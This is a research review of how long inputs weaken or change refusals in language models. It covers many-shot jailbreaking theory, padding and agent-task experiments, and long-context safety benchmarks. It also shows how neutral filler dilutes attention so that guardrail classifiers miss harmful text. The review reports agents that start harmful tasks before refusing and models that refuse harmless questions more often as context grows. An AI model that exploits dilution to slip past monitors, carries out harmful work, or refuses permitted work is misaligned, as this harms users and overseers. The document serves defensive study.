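The gradient version starts from how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses context. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current token. A feedforward layer then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, *W*. Changing the context changes the vector that reaches *W*, but changing *W* and leaving the vector alone could produce the same output.

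For example, suppose the weight is a single number, 2, and the attention layer passes on 3 without the context and 4.5 with it. The output with the context is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the context, the model would also produce 9 if its weight were 3, so the context has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that this works for whole matrices. If *A*(*x*) is the attention output for a token *x* alone and *A*(*C*, *x*) is the output with context *C*, the smallest equivalent change is

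Δ*W* = *W* · [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] · *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

They also showed that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of changes that looks like gradient descent. The model's weights never change, but the output is exactly the same as if they had.

This result is much weaker than it may sound. The identity holds for any prompt, even one with no examples, and for any weights, even those of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on some loss. The important question is whether that loss corresponds to the task in the examples. They established an exact match for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, where reading the examples is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on a linear regression. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of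 the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to more layers and positions, again checking it on linear regression.

For many-shot jailbreaking, the theory needs a stronger claim, namely that harmful examples push the model in the direction that fine-tuning on them would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made this claim. Their argument has two steps. They take the model's state after reading *N* examples to be the state it would reach after one small training step on those examples. They then use a Taylor expansion, keeping only the first-order term, to work out how such a step would move the internal representation *Z* of a request *x*:

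Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(*η*/*N*) · Σᵢ ∇*Z*(*x*) · ∇*L*ᵢ

- *L*ᵢ is the loss on the harmful answer in example *i*, and −∇*L*ᵢ is the change in the weights that makes that answer more likely.
- ∇*Z*(*x*) describes how the representation of the request responds to changes in the weights.
- *η* is the size of the training step.
- The terms left out grow with *η*², so they are small only if the step is small.

The first step defines the representation after reading the examples as the one that training would produce. The expansion therefore assumes that the examples move the representation as training would and only describes the consequences, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues present it as a proof.

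The formula also doesn't easily explain why more examples make the attack stronger. Because it divides by *N*, it gives the average effect of the examples instead of their total. Thirty-two similar examples would move the representation no further than one, unless the step size *η* grew with the number of examples. But a large *η* would make the first-order approximation less reliable.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of ordinary text classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted model's predictions differed more from the fine-tuned model's than from its own when the examples were reordered. The prompted model was also more sensitive to order than the fine-tuned one.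 Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence of the two processes remains an open hypothesis. Their model is old and they did not test refusals, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues report no similar comparison between a model prompted with harmful examples and one fine-tuned on them.

### The drift of a harmful request

The main direct evidence from Chen, Zhang and colleagues comes from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests sent alone. They then mapped these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The harmful requests fell in one region of the map and the harmless ones in another. They then placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and plotted the activations at the last token of the prompt.

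After one example, the request still lay in the harmful region in both models. It moved toward the harmless region each time the number of examples increased, and after 16 it lay entirely on the harmless side. This steady movement fits the idea that each example adds a small push. It also fits the Bayesian account, since Bigelow and colleagues expect examples to move a model's internal state gradually from one pattern to another.

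This two-dimensional map leaves out most of what happens in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a request's position on it doesn't seem to determine whether a model refuses. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to only 22% of HarmBench requests after 32 examples, although its plotted request had crossed to the harmless side by 16 examples. The map came from requests sent alone, and the experiment had no comparison with harmless examples, so some of the movement could come from having any earlier dialogue in the prompt.

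### One refusal as a test of the theory

If harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of a refusal should act like a small amount of safety training and push the other way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues based their defense on this idea. The example they add after the request is a short exchange in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. Besides HarmBench, they tried it on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. These are the attack success rates for many-shot prompts, in percent, as judged by an automated classifier:

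| Model | HarmBench, no defense | HarmBench, one refusal | AdvBench, no defense | AdvBench, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

Needless refusals rose only slightly. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 19.7%, and Llama's rose by a similar amount. On OKTest, a set of everyday questions, the rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. Fine-tuning Llama with an existing defense called MUSE raised its refusal rates much more, to 28.0% on XSTest and 17.0% on OKTest, and 25.0% of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

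This works well as a defense, but it is weaker support for the theory because several of the results don't follow from the formula. The order of gradients doesn't affect their sum, yet the same refusal had very little effect at the start of the prompt and a large effect at the end. If the effects simply added up, ten examples should also do more than one, but another defense that puts ten safety examples in the prompt only cut Llama's rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 55.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large and concentrated gradient, but they did not measure it, and a larger gradient would not explain why position matters so much.

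The placement of the refusal raises another difficulty. They write the total shift in the request's representation as the sum of a harmful push from the examples and a safe push from the refusal. But in the kind of model they tested, each token can draw only on the text before it, as Shen and colleagues note. A refusal that comes after the request can't alter the representation of the request's tokens and can affect only later positions, including the one where the model begins its answer.

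The defense also stopped attacks that don't rely on a list of harmful examples. With the added refusal, the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, fell from 77.0% to zero on Llama and from 46.0% to zero on GPT-4o. This suggests that the refusal does something more general than cancel the effect of harmful examples. It may remind the model to refuse, much as a short written warning with no examples did for Claude 2.0.

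With the added exchange, Llama still answered most harmless requests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. It therefore seems unlikely that the exchange made the model treat the original request as finished and stop trying to answer it, because harmless requests should then have failed as well.

### What the theory predicts for harmless filler

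Both accounts imply that irrelevant text should leave refusals unchanged. In the Bayesian version, a passage that is equally probable under the compliant and refusing patterns does not change the odds between them, whether it has 100 tokens or 100,000. In the gradient version, text without harmful answers does not train the model to give them. The general identity proved by Dherin and colleagues does not imply this, because any text that alters the attention output counts as a change to the weights.

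However, harmless text is not always neutral. Dai and Patel suggest that a run of ordinary helpful answers can count as evidence that the assistant is careful. An encyclopedia article about rivers should be closer to neutral, since it doesn't show how an assistant responds to requests.

Even a slight bias in the filler could add up over a long prompt. Suppose the filler consists of 1,000 paragraphs, each 1% more probable under the compliant pattern. If later paragraphs count as much as earlier ones, they would multiply the odds of that pattern by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, turning odds of 1 to 999 into 21 to 1. A drop in refusals with one kind of filler would therefore not refute the theory. If several unrelated kinds all lowered refusals by similar amounts, length itself would be a more likely cause than hidden evidence for compliance.

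## Experiments that add irrelevant text or long documents to a harmful request

If only examples of compliance weaken refusals, a model should refuse a harmful request after 100,000 tokens of fiction or gibberish at least as often as it refuses the same request on its own. Researchers test this with padding, which is text added to a prompt only to make it longer. Related studies use long documents that someone might really paste into a prompt, such as a web article on the subject of the request. This is closer to ordinary use but isolates the effect of length less well than padding does.

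### Padding combined with a jailbreak

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about the effect of length in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained an instruction, then filler, then a harmful request. The filler was harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, a mixture of the two, a single pair repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text (lorem ipsum). GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

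The content of the filler made little difference. Harmless pairs weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones, and often more in the Llama models. Placeholder text was at least as effective as harmful pairs. To separate length from the number of examples, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful pairs, averaging about 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens each. The attack success rate followed total length much more closely than the number of pairs, so they concluded that length was the primary factor.

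The results with harmless filler seem to challenge both the Bayesian and the gradient accounts, since placeholder text contains no evidence that the assistant complies with anything. But those runs also had a malicious instruction at the top, a jailbreak that pushes the model toward compliance by itself. In other runs, Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction, with harmful examples as the filler. The models mostly resisted, and the attacks became more successful only near the maximum length. The main experiments did not pair harmless filler with the safe instruction, which would test length alone, so they show only that length changes how well a jailbreak works.

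Longer prompts did not always work better, either. With the malicious instruction, the success rate peaked at a fairly short length, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum. The rate may have fallen because filler pushes the malicious instruction further from the request, which weakens the jailbreak. Kim and colleagues did not vary the distance separately, so this is only a guess.

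Their choice of requests also affects the result. They started from a larger set and kept 50 requests that the models refused when the prompt had a safe instruction and no filler. This sensibly removed ambiguous requests, but it also meant that refusals started at 100%. Any disturbance to the models could then only lower the rate, even if the same disturbance would make refusals more likely on requests that the models sometimes answer. A test for erratic behavior needs both requests that the models refuse and requests that they sometimes answer.

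Training may explain why harmless filler worked better than harmful examples. Kim and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, only the harmful examples were effective. After tuning, they were less effective and the harmless ones were more so. Meta had added training data against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to be careful after a series of harmful answers but not after harmless ones. That would be a case of mismatched generalization, with safety training unexpectedly failing to carry over to harmless contexts. However, the untuned model had not been trained to refuse, so after hundreds of harmless pairs it may just have continued the pattern of harmless answers.

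In Dai and Patel's tests, harmless examples had the opposite effect on the same tuned model. Those examples came before harmful ones, rather than alone after a malicious instruction. Harmless dialogue may therefore strengthen refusals in one prompt and weaken them in another, so it is a poor substitute for neutral text.

### Padding in agent tasks

In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues padded harmful tasks without putting a malicious instruction at the top. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of 44 tasks in eight categories that gives an agent harmful jobs, such as spreading disinformation, and simulated tools for doing them. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that an agent willing to help would not fail for lack of ability. A rubric scored how much of each task the agent completed,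 and a language model judged whether the agent had refused. The researchers also ran harmless tasks under the same conditions.

Their main experiment placed random tokens after the task description, up to 200,000 of them where the model's window allowed it. The four models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
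| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Changed little, then jumped near the end of the window | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The two figures for Grok come from the same paper, by Hadeliya and colleagues. The abstract gives about 10%, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. Both figures show a clear drop, but its size is uncertain, so quoting only the 10% figure could mislead.

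Either way, Grok did not get better at harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens it could no longer do the harmless tasks, and its performance on the harmful ones had collapsed too. A model that neither refuses nor completes the task resembles the confused model in the earlier worked example, whose refusal rate was little evidence of its willingness to help with harm. Grok's refusals began to fall after only about 5,000 tokens, whereas its performance began to collapse between 50,000 and 100,000. The early decline in refusals is therefore harder to attribute to confusion. But even then its harmful-task score stayed close to its score without padding, so fewer refusals did not clearly lead to more completed harmful tasks.

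GPT-4.1-nano has the reverse problem in that it appears to have become safer. Its score on harmless tasks halved, while its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. The rise in refusals accounts for the difference fairly well. The share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and multiplying that by the halving of ability gives 0.32, or about a third. So the additional refusals probably prevented some harm, whatever caused them.

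Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that safety training was not the cause. A model might reasonably decline a task followed by 200,000 random tokens, and a judge might count a statement that the model cannot continue as a refusal. The judge in most of these tests was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that was also one of the models under test. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its abilities kept declining. This drop in refusals is inconsistent with a safety mechanism that strengthens steadily with length.

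Refusals can also rise with context length on harmless questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with a false premise, where the right response is to point out the error. As the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku went from declining none of these questions to declining 89.6%. Sonnet 5, a larger Claude model, reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. The models did not accept the false premises more often. If the questions had been harmful requests, the same rise in refusals would have looked like a large gain in safety.

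#### The kind and position of the padding

Random tokens are unusual in a prompt, so Hadeliya and colleagues also tried three other kinds of padding: fiction, Wikipedia and textbook material related to the category of harm, and other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work when the padding was fiction, followed by related reference text, random tokens and other tasks. Grok's scores were similar for all four kinds of padding, and all of them collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

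The order for GPT-4.1-nano seems to reflect how much each kind of padding confused the model. Fiction is easy to ignore, whereas a list of similar tasks gives the agent many chances to work on the wrong one. There is no sign that related material made this agent more willing to help with harm, since it completed less of the harmful work with related reference text than with fiction. But task scores combine willingness with ability, so they could hide a small change in willingness.

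GPT-4.1-nano and Grok kept more of their ability on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task description than when it came after. The prompts were the same length in both cases, so length cannot explain the difference. Padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the agent starts work, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of such a gap in training. Their headline figures come from prompts with the padding after the task, although padding before it is closer to what happens when a user gives a new order late in a long session.

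#### Refusals after the work has begun

An agent can refuse a harmful request immediately, or start the task and refuse later. Hadeliya and colleagues call it a delayed refusal if the agent used at least one tool first. For example, an agent might run the searches for a disinformation campaign and refuse only when it has to post the results. If a study reports a single refusal rate, immediate and delayed refusals look equally safe, though in this example the agent has already gathered the material. Some harm could already be done by then, especially if the early steps involve copying private data.

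Delayed refusals made up a small share of all refusals, but their share grew with context length, most of all in Grok. The counts are consistent with at least two explanations. Padding may make the harm harder to recognize from the task description, so that the agent notices it only at an obviously harmful step. Or the agent may make a few tool calls, get confused and give up.

The study has other limits. Three of the four models ran through an intermediary service that may apply its own safety filters. GPT-5 refused so often from the start that it left little harmful behavior to measure. The study also used only 44 tasks, and repeating them with different random seeds stabilizes the averages but doesn't widen the range of tasks tested.

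### Long documents on the subject of the request

Benchmarks built on natural documents are more realistic but allow less control over content. The contexts in *LongSafety*, the 2025 benchmark by Lu, Cheng and colleagues, average 5,424 words, or perhaps 7,000 tokens. The accompanying instructions cover seven kinds of harm, including biased opinions and illegal activities, and six kinds of task, including summarizing, rewriting and role-playing. Lu and colleagues tested 16 models on the instructions with and without the documents.

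Every model gave fewer safe responses with the documents, but the two scores were calculated differently. A model had to answer safely once without a document but twice with one, first with the instruction before the document and then with it after. Requiring two safe answers could lower the score even if the document had no effect. In that case, if the two answers were independent, the chance that both were safe would be the square of the rate without a document. The middle column below gives that square, and all figures are percentages.

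| Model | Safe without a document | Expected if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent | Safe with a document in both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 81 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 88 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 59 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 31 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 59 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 55 | 13.4 |
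| Mistral 7B | 39.6 | 16 | 12.3 |

A model's two answers to the same instruction are probably alike more often than they would be by chance, so the scoring rule should lower scores by less than the middle column implies. It could still account for most of the apparent decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral 7B, but not for the declines in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the documents had a very large effect. Those last two models did well on the instructions alone, and their results are the best evidence in the benchmark that safety on short prompts does not predict safety on long ones.

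Some of the remaining decline may come from the material that a document supplies. An instruction to summarize the ways of stealing personal data described in a text can't do much damage without the text. With documents, responses to summarizing, rewriting, brainstorming and other generation tasks were safe less than 30% of the time, compared with 46.3% for question answering. The rates for all of these tasks were higher without documents, but a fair comparison would need a short text that is equally informative.

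Lu and colleagues came close to such a comparison in two smaller experiments. In the first, they paired each of 400 instructions with its original document, an unrelated document from the benchmark, or random words of the same length. All four models, two from the GPT-4o family and two from the Llama 3.1 family, were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. Most of the Llama models' decline in safety came from adding any text at all, while the subject of the text mattered more for the GPT-4o models.

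In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the text. They split 200 of the longest documents into paragraphs, ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the harmful subject, and built shorter versions of different lengths, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed. Each extension added paragraphs less relevant than the earlier ones, so the continuing decline in the Llama models looks like an effect of length, while the GPT-4o models seem to have responded to the subject matter.

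Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, report that harmless text on the same subject as a request weakened refusals in several models, but irrelevant text had much less effect on the Llama model used for the comparison. This only partly agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found that meaningless text also weakened safety behavior in Llama models.

#### LongSafetyBench

Huang and colleagues released a separate benchmark, LongSafetyBench, alongside the training data in their own *LongSafety*. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions across ten tasks, averaging 41,900 tokens, much longer than Lu and colleagues' inputs. Its HarmAwareness score is the share of questions on which the model's choice shows awareness of the danger, and its SafeResponse score is the share on which the model also picks the safe reply. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0% on HarmAwareness and 43.2%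 on SafeResponse, so on about a fifth of the questions it chose a reply that showed awareness of the danger but was still unsafe.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues cut inputs above 32,000 tokens by removing text from the middle. They then repeated the test at 64,000 and 128,000. These are the SafeResponse scores of six open models before any training on the new data, beside their scores on SafetyBench, an existing set of short multiple-choice questions:

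| Model | SafetyBench (short) | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.0 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 80.8 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| InternLM3 8B | 79.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 49.2 |

The short and long columns use different questions, so the large gap between them doesn't measure the effect of length. The rankings are more informative. As in the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, results on short tests didn't predict results on long ones well. Qwen2.5 7B scored worst on the short questions and best at 32,000 tokens, while InternLM2.5 7B fell from first to fifth.

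The scores barely changed from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, except that one Llama model's score rose and the other's fell. If the longer settings only raised the limit at which Huang and colleagues cut the text, most questions would have stayed the same, since the average question is under 42,000 tokens. In that case, the flat scores are partly a result of the design and are weaker evidence that length has no effect.

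Content made a bigger difference. Five of the six models scored lowest on tasks whose whole context was harmful, such as crime fiction or a list of harmful dialogues. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57% when only the question was harmful, 43% when part of the context was, and 30% when all of it was. These groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. The multiple-choice format tests whether a model can pick out a safe reply, but a model that can do this may still write an unsafe one. The commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally did better than open models without special training.

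### Plain requests to newer models

Most of the models so far date from 2024. A control experiment by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gives a cleaner test on newer ones, though not on today's leading models. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and inserted each one, word for word, at a random point in text from unrelated books. A neutral question then asked the model to describe the procedure in the inserted material. There was no malicious instruction and no example of compliance. These are the percentages of responses that did not fully carry out the harmful request:

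| Model | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of all 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Gemini 3 Flash differed sharply from the average. It carried out none of the requests without the book text, but 45% of them at 64,000 tokens. The other 14 models refused about 97% on average at that length. The refusal rate of Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model in the same family, fell by only four points.

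A response counts as safe here if the model overlooked the request, so the results could make models that are bad at searching long texts look safer than they are. Fu and colleagues ran harmless versions of the same test on GPT-OSS-20B, which handled 95% correctly without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. If it also missed a quarter of the harmful requests, it found about 75 of the 100 and gave a harmful answer to one, a rate of only 1.3%. For this model at least, the high score therefore reflects refusals rather than missed requests. The same correction would make Gemini 3 Flash's result worse. Developers may also have raised these scores by training their models on very similar requests, since AdvBench dates from 2023 and is widely used.

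Fu and colleagues compared this control with prompts in which the model has to infer the harmful aim by combining several passages. Models were far less safe on those prompts, even without book text, and adding book text lowered their safety further, mostly in the first 16,000 tokens. They usually succeeded at the same kind of inference when the aim was harmless, so an inability to combine passages does not fully explain the result. More time to reason helped but did not close the gap. The greater danger in a long document may therefore be that harm becomes harder to recognize, which can happen even at modest lengths. *LongGuard* (2026) describes a related test for guardrail classifiers, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. One version surrounds a harmful passage with neutral text, and another repeats the passage until it fills the same length. Comparing the two separates the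 effect of dilution from that of length.

Length alone has an erratic effect on refusals and does not consistently lower them. The same kind of padding moved the refusal rates of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast in opposite directions, and 64,000 tokens of fiction made Gemini 3 Flash comply with many requests it otherwise refused but did not weaken GPT-5.2's refusals. A universal effect of long inputs would not vary this much between models, so the differences probably come from how each developer trained its model and how well that training carries over to long prompts. The Gemini 3 Flash result also shows that neutral text can be enough to cause a serious failure, which neither the Bayesian nor the gradient account predicts. For the models that passed, the evidence on plain requests in ordinary prose extends only to 64,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window.

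## Measurements of attention inside models reading long inputs

Attention dilution is one possible reason neutral text can weaken refusals, as it did in Gemini 3 Flash. A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its context, so any one passage's share tends to fall as the context grows. If a harmful passage gets too little attention, the model may fail to react to it.

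### How a model divides its attention

In an attention layer, the current token produces a vector called a query, and each token in the context produces a vector called a key. The product of the query and a key, after scaling, is that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token with score *s* receives the share

*a* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ))

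where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The layer uses these shares as weights when it averages information from the context. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, which compute their own queries and keys.

The attention a token gets is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a token that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times as much attention.

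| Other tokens in the context | Share of attention on the passage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fillers scoring −5 | 0.96 |
| 32,000 fillers scoring −5 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 fillers scoring −5 | 0.02 |
| 5 rivals scoring 5, no filler | 0.17 |

In this example, five strong rivals reduce the passage's share of attention more than 32,000 weak ones do. A model could also offset the extra filler by raising the passage's score. To keep the share at 0.96 as the number of fillers grows from 1,000 to 32,000, it would have to raise the score by ln 32, or about 3.5 points.

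The scores in this example are close to real ones. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed a passage that answers a question among other passages and measured the scores in Llama 3.1 8B, looking only at the small group of heads mainly responsible for finding relevant text. The answer passage scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. On average, each token of a related passage received about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler.

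Gao and colleagues kept the context at 128,000 tokens and replaced increasing amounts of the filler with related passages. Accuracy fell in the way the formula suggests. For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions, replacing the first 10% of the filler caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. In the formula, the first few related passages already make up most of the sum in the denominator, so later ones change the attention share much less.

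### Harmful text surrounded by harmless text

*LongGuard* connects dilution to safety most directly, although it tested guardrail classifiers, not chat models. Its main test takes a text with a known label from one of 17 safety benchmarks and surrounds it with Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 32,768 words. Screening first removed any passage that a guardrail had flagged. The control repeats the harmful text to the same length, so nothing dilutes it.

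With harmless filler, the 13 guardrail models caught an average of 76% of unsafe texts at 256 words but only 25% at 32,768. With repeated harmful text, the average fell from 85% to 68%. The paper lists 15 guardrails because it includes two of the models at two levels of strictness. The averages use the stricter level.

The loss was about 51 points with dilution and 18 without it, so dilution seems to account for roughly two-thirds of the loss. That split is approximate because repeating a text hundreds of times gives a guardrail many chances to detect the harm, which could hide some of the effect of length.

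The models differed a great deal, as these percentages with harmless filler show:

| Guardrail | Unsafe texts caught, 256 words | Unsafe texts caught, 32,768 words | Safe texts passed, 256 words | Safe texts passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
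| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |

ShieldGemma eventually labeled everything safe. WildGuard also got worse at recognizing safe texts, largely because 40% of its outputs at the longest length were unreadable and counted as errors. Across the guardrails, accuracy on safe texts barely changed, so most guardrails were increasingly labeling texts safe rather than guessing at random.

Adding filler mattered more than the kind of filler used. When conversations, computer code or Chinese text replaced the English Wikipedia passages, the share of unsafe texts that six guardrails caught was still 33 to 41 points lower at the longest length than at the shortest. Wikipedia passages on the same subject as the harmful text reduced detection slightly less than random ones did. Related text may help a guardrail by keeping the input focused on the risky subject, whereas it competes with the answer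 when a model is searching for one fact.

### From attention to the verdict

*LongGuard* also measured attention and output scores in six of the models at the last token of the input, where a guardrail computes its verdict. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five. The output score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe" in all six models, and in several of them it often dropped below the "safe" score, which reverses the verdict. When the harmful text was repeated, attention on it rose and most models' output scores held steady.

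After adjusting for length, attention still correlated with the gap in output scores (0.65), and that gap still correlated with the share of unsafe texts caught (0.83). These figures come from only six models at eight lengths, and an unmeasured factor could still drive all three measures. *LongGuard* therefore describes the results as consistent with a causal chain but does not claim to have proved one.

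Interventions give stronger evidence. At lengths of 8,000 words and more, hiding the filler from the guardrails raised the share of unsafe texts they caught from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the filler removes all its effects at once, so this result can't isolate the effect of dilution. A narrower experiment multiplied the attention on the harmful text by two, four or eight in a selected 5% of heads. The guardrails caught 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points more unsafe texts, respectively, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in the selected heads therefore influences the verdict, but it is only part of the explanation, because even the eightfold increase gained less than a third as much as hiding the filler.

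Before developers fine-tuned them into guardrails, the general-purpose models already relied on much the same heads to read the harmful passages. Fine-tuning made these heads concentrate on those passages more strongly. If refusals in chat models work similarly, safety training may depend on reading abilities learned in pretraining and have the same limits.

#### Remedies

The simpler of the two remedies in *LongGuard* splits the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classifies each one separately, and flags the whole input if any chunk looks unsafe. The other sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their attention scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between the scores. In both cases, the settings come from a table and depend on the length of the input and whether it is a prompt or a response.

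| Six-guardrail average | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for unsafe texts | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to a single pass | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Chunking catches more unsafe texts but also raises many more false alarms, because each chunk is another chance to make a mistake. A 32,768-word text splits into 512 chunks of 64 words, and the guardrails wrongly flagged 75% of safe texts at that length. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per chunk would produce that figure.

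Chunking also raised detection of many-shot jailbreaks from 74% to 100%. That test contained only attacks, so it did not measure how chunking performs on long harmless conversations. A guardrail that sees one chunk at a time would probably miss harm that appears only when several passages are read together, as in the hardest prompts of Fu and colleagues.

Sharpening attention only works if it is done in selected parts of the model. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention throughout Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell. They suggest that the rest of the model had learned to work with the original scaling.

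### Length alone or competing content

Dilution comes from other text, so it should disappear if the model can't see that text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a loss in performance that remained even then. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 24.2%, although it could still recite the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases.

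Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell, even when the spaces came first and the information was right beside the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost between 20 and 50 points on four kinds of task, and Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34.

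Commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. (The results for Claude are harder to trust, since the paper gives identical figures for two different tasks.)

Liu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the sentence was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

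Contradictory codes caused most of the drop in the correct code's log-probability. At 2,048 tokens, the drop was 0.03 nats when no other sentence mentioned the river, 1.37 nats with one contradictory code and 3.45 nats with six or more. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, sentences about the codes of other things had little effect.

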